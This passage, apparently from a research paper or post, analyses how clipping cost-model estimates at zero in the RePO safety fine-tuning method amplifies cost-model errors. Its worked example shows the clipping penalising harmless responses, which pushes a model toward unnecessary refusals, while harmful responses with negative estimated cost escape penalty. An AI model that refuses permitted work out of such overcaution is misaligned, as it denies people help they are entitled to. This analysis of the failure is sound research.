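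Cost models often make errors. The one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds agreed with human safety labels 85.83% of the time. Clipping costs at 0 makes such errors matter more. Suppose a set of responses has a true cost of −1 and the cost model's error is equally likely to be 3 or −3. The estimated costs are then 2 and −4, which average −1. But the average of max(C, 0) is 1, so RePO penalises harmless responses, which can push the model towards unnecessary refusals. If a harmful response gets an estimated cost below 0, RePO doesn't penalise it.
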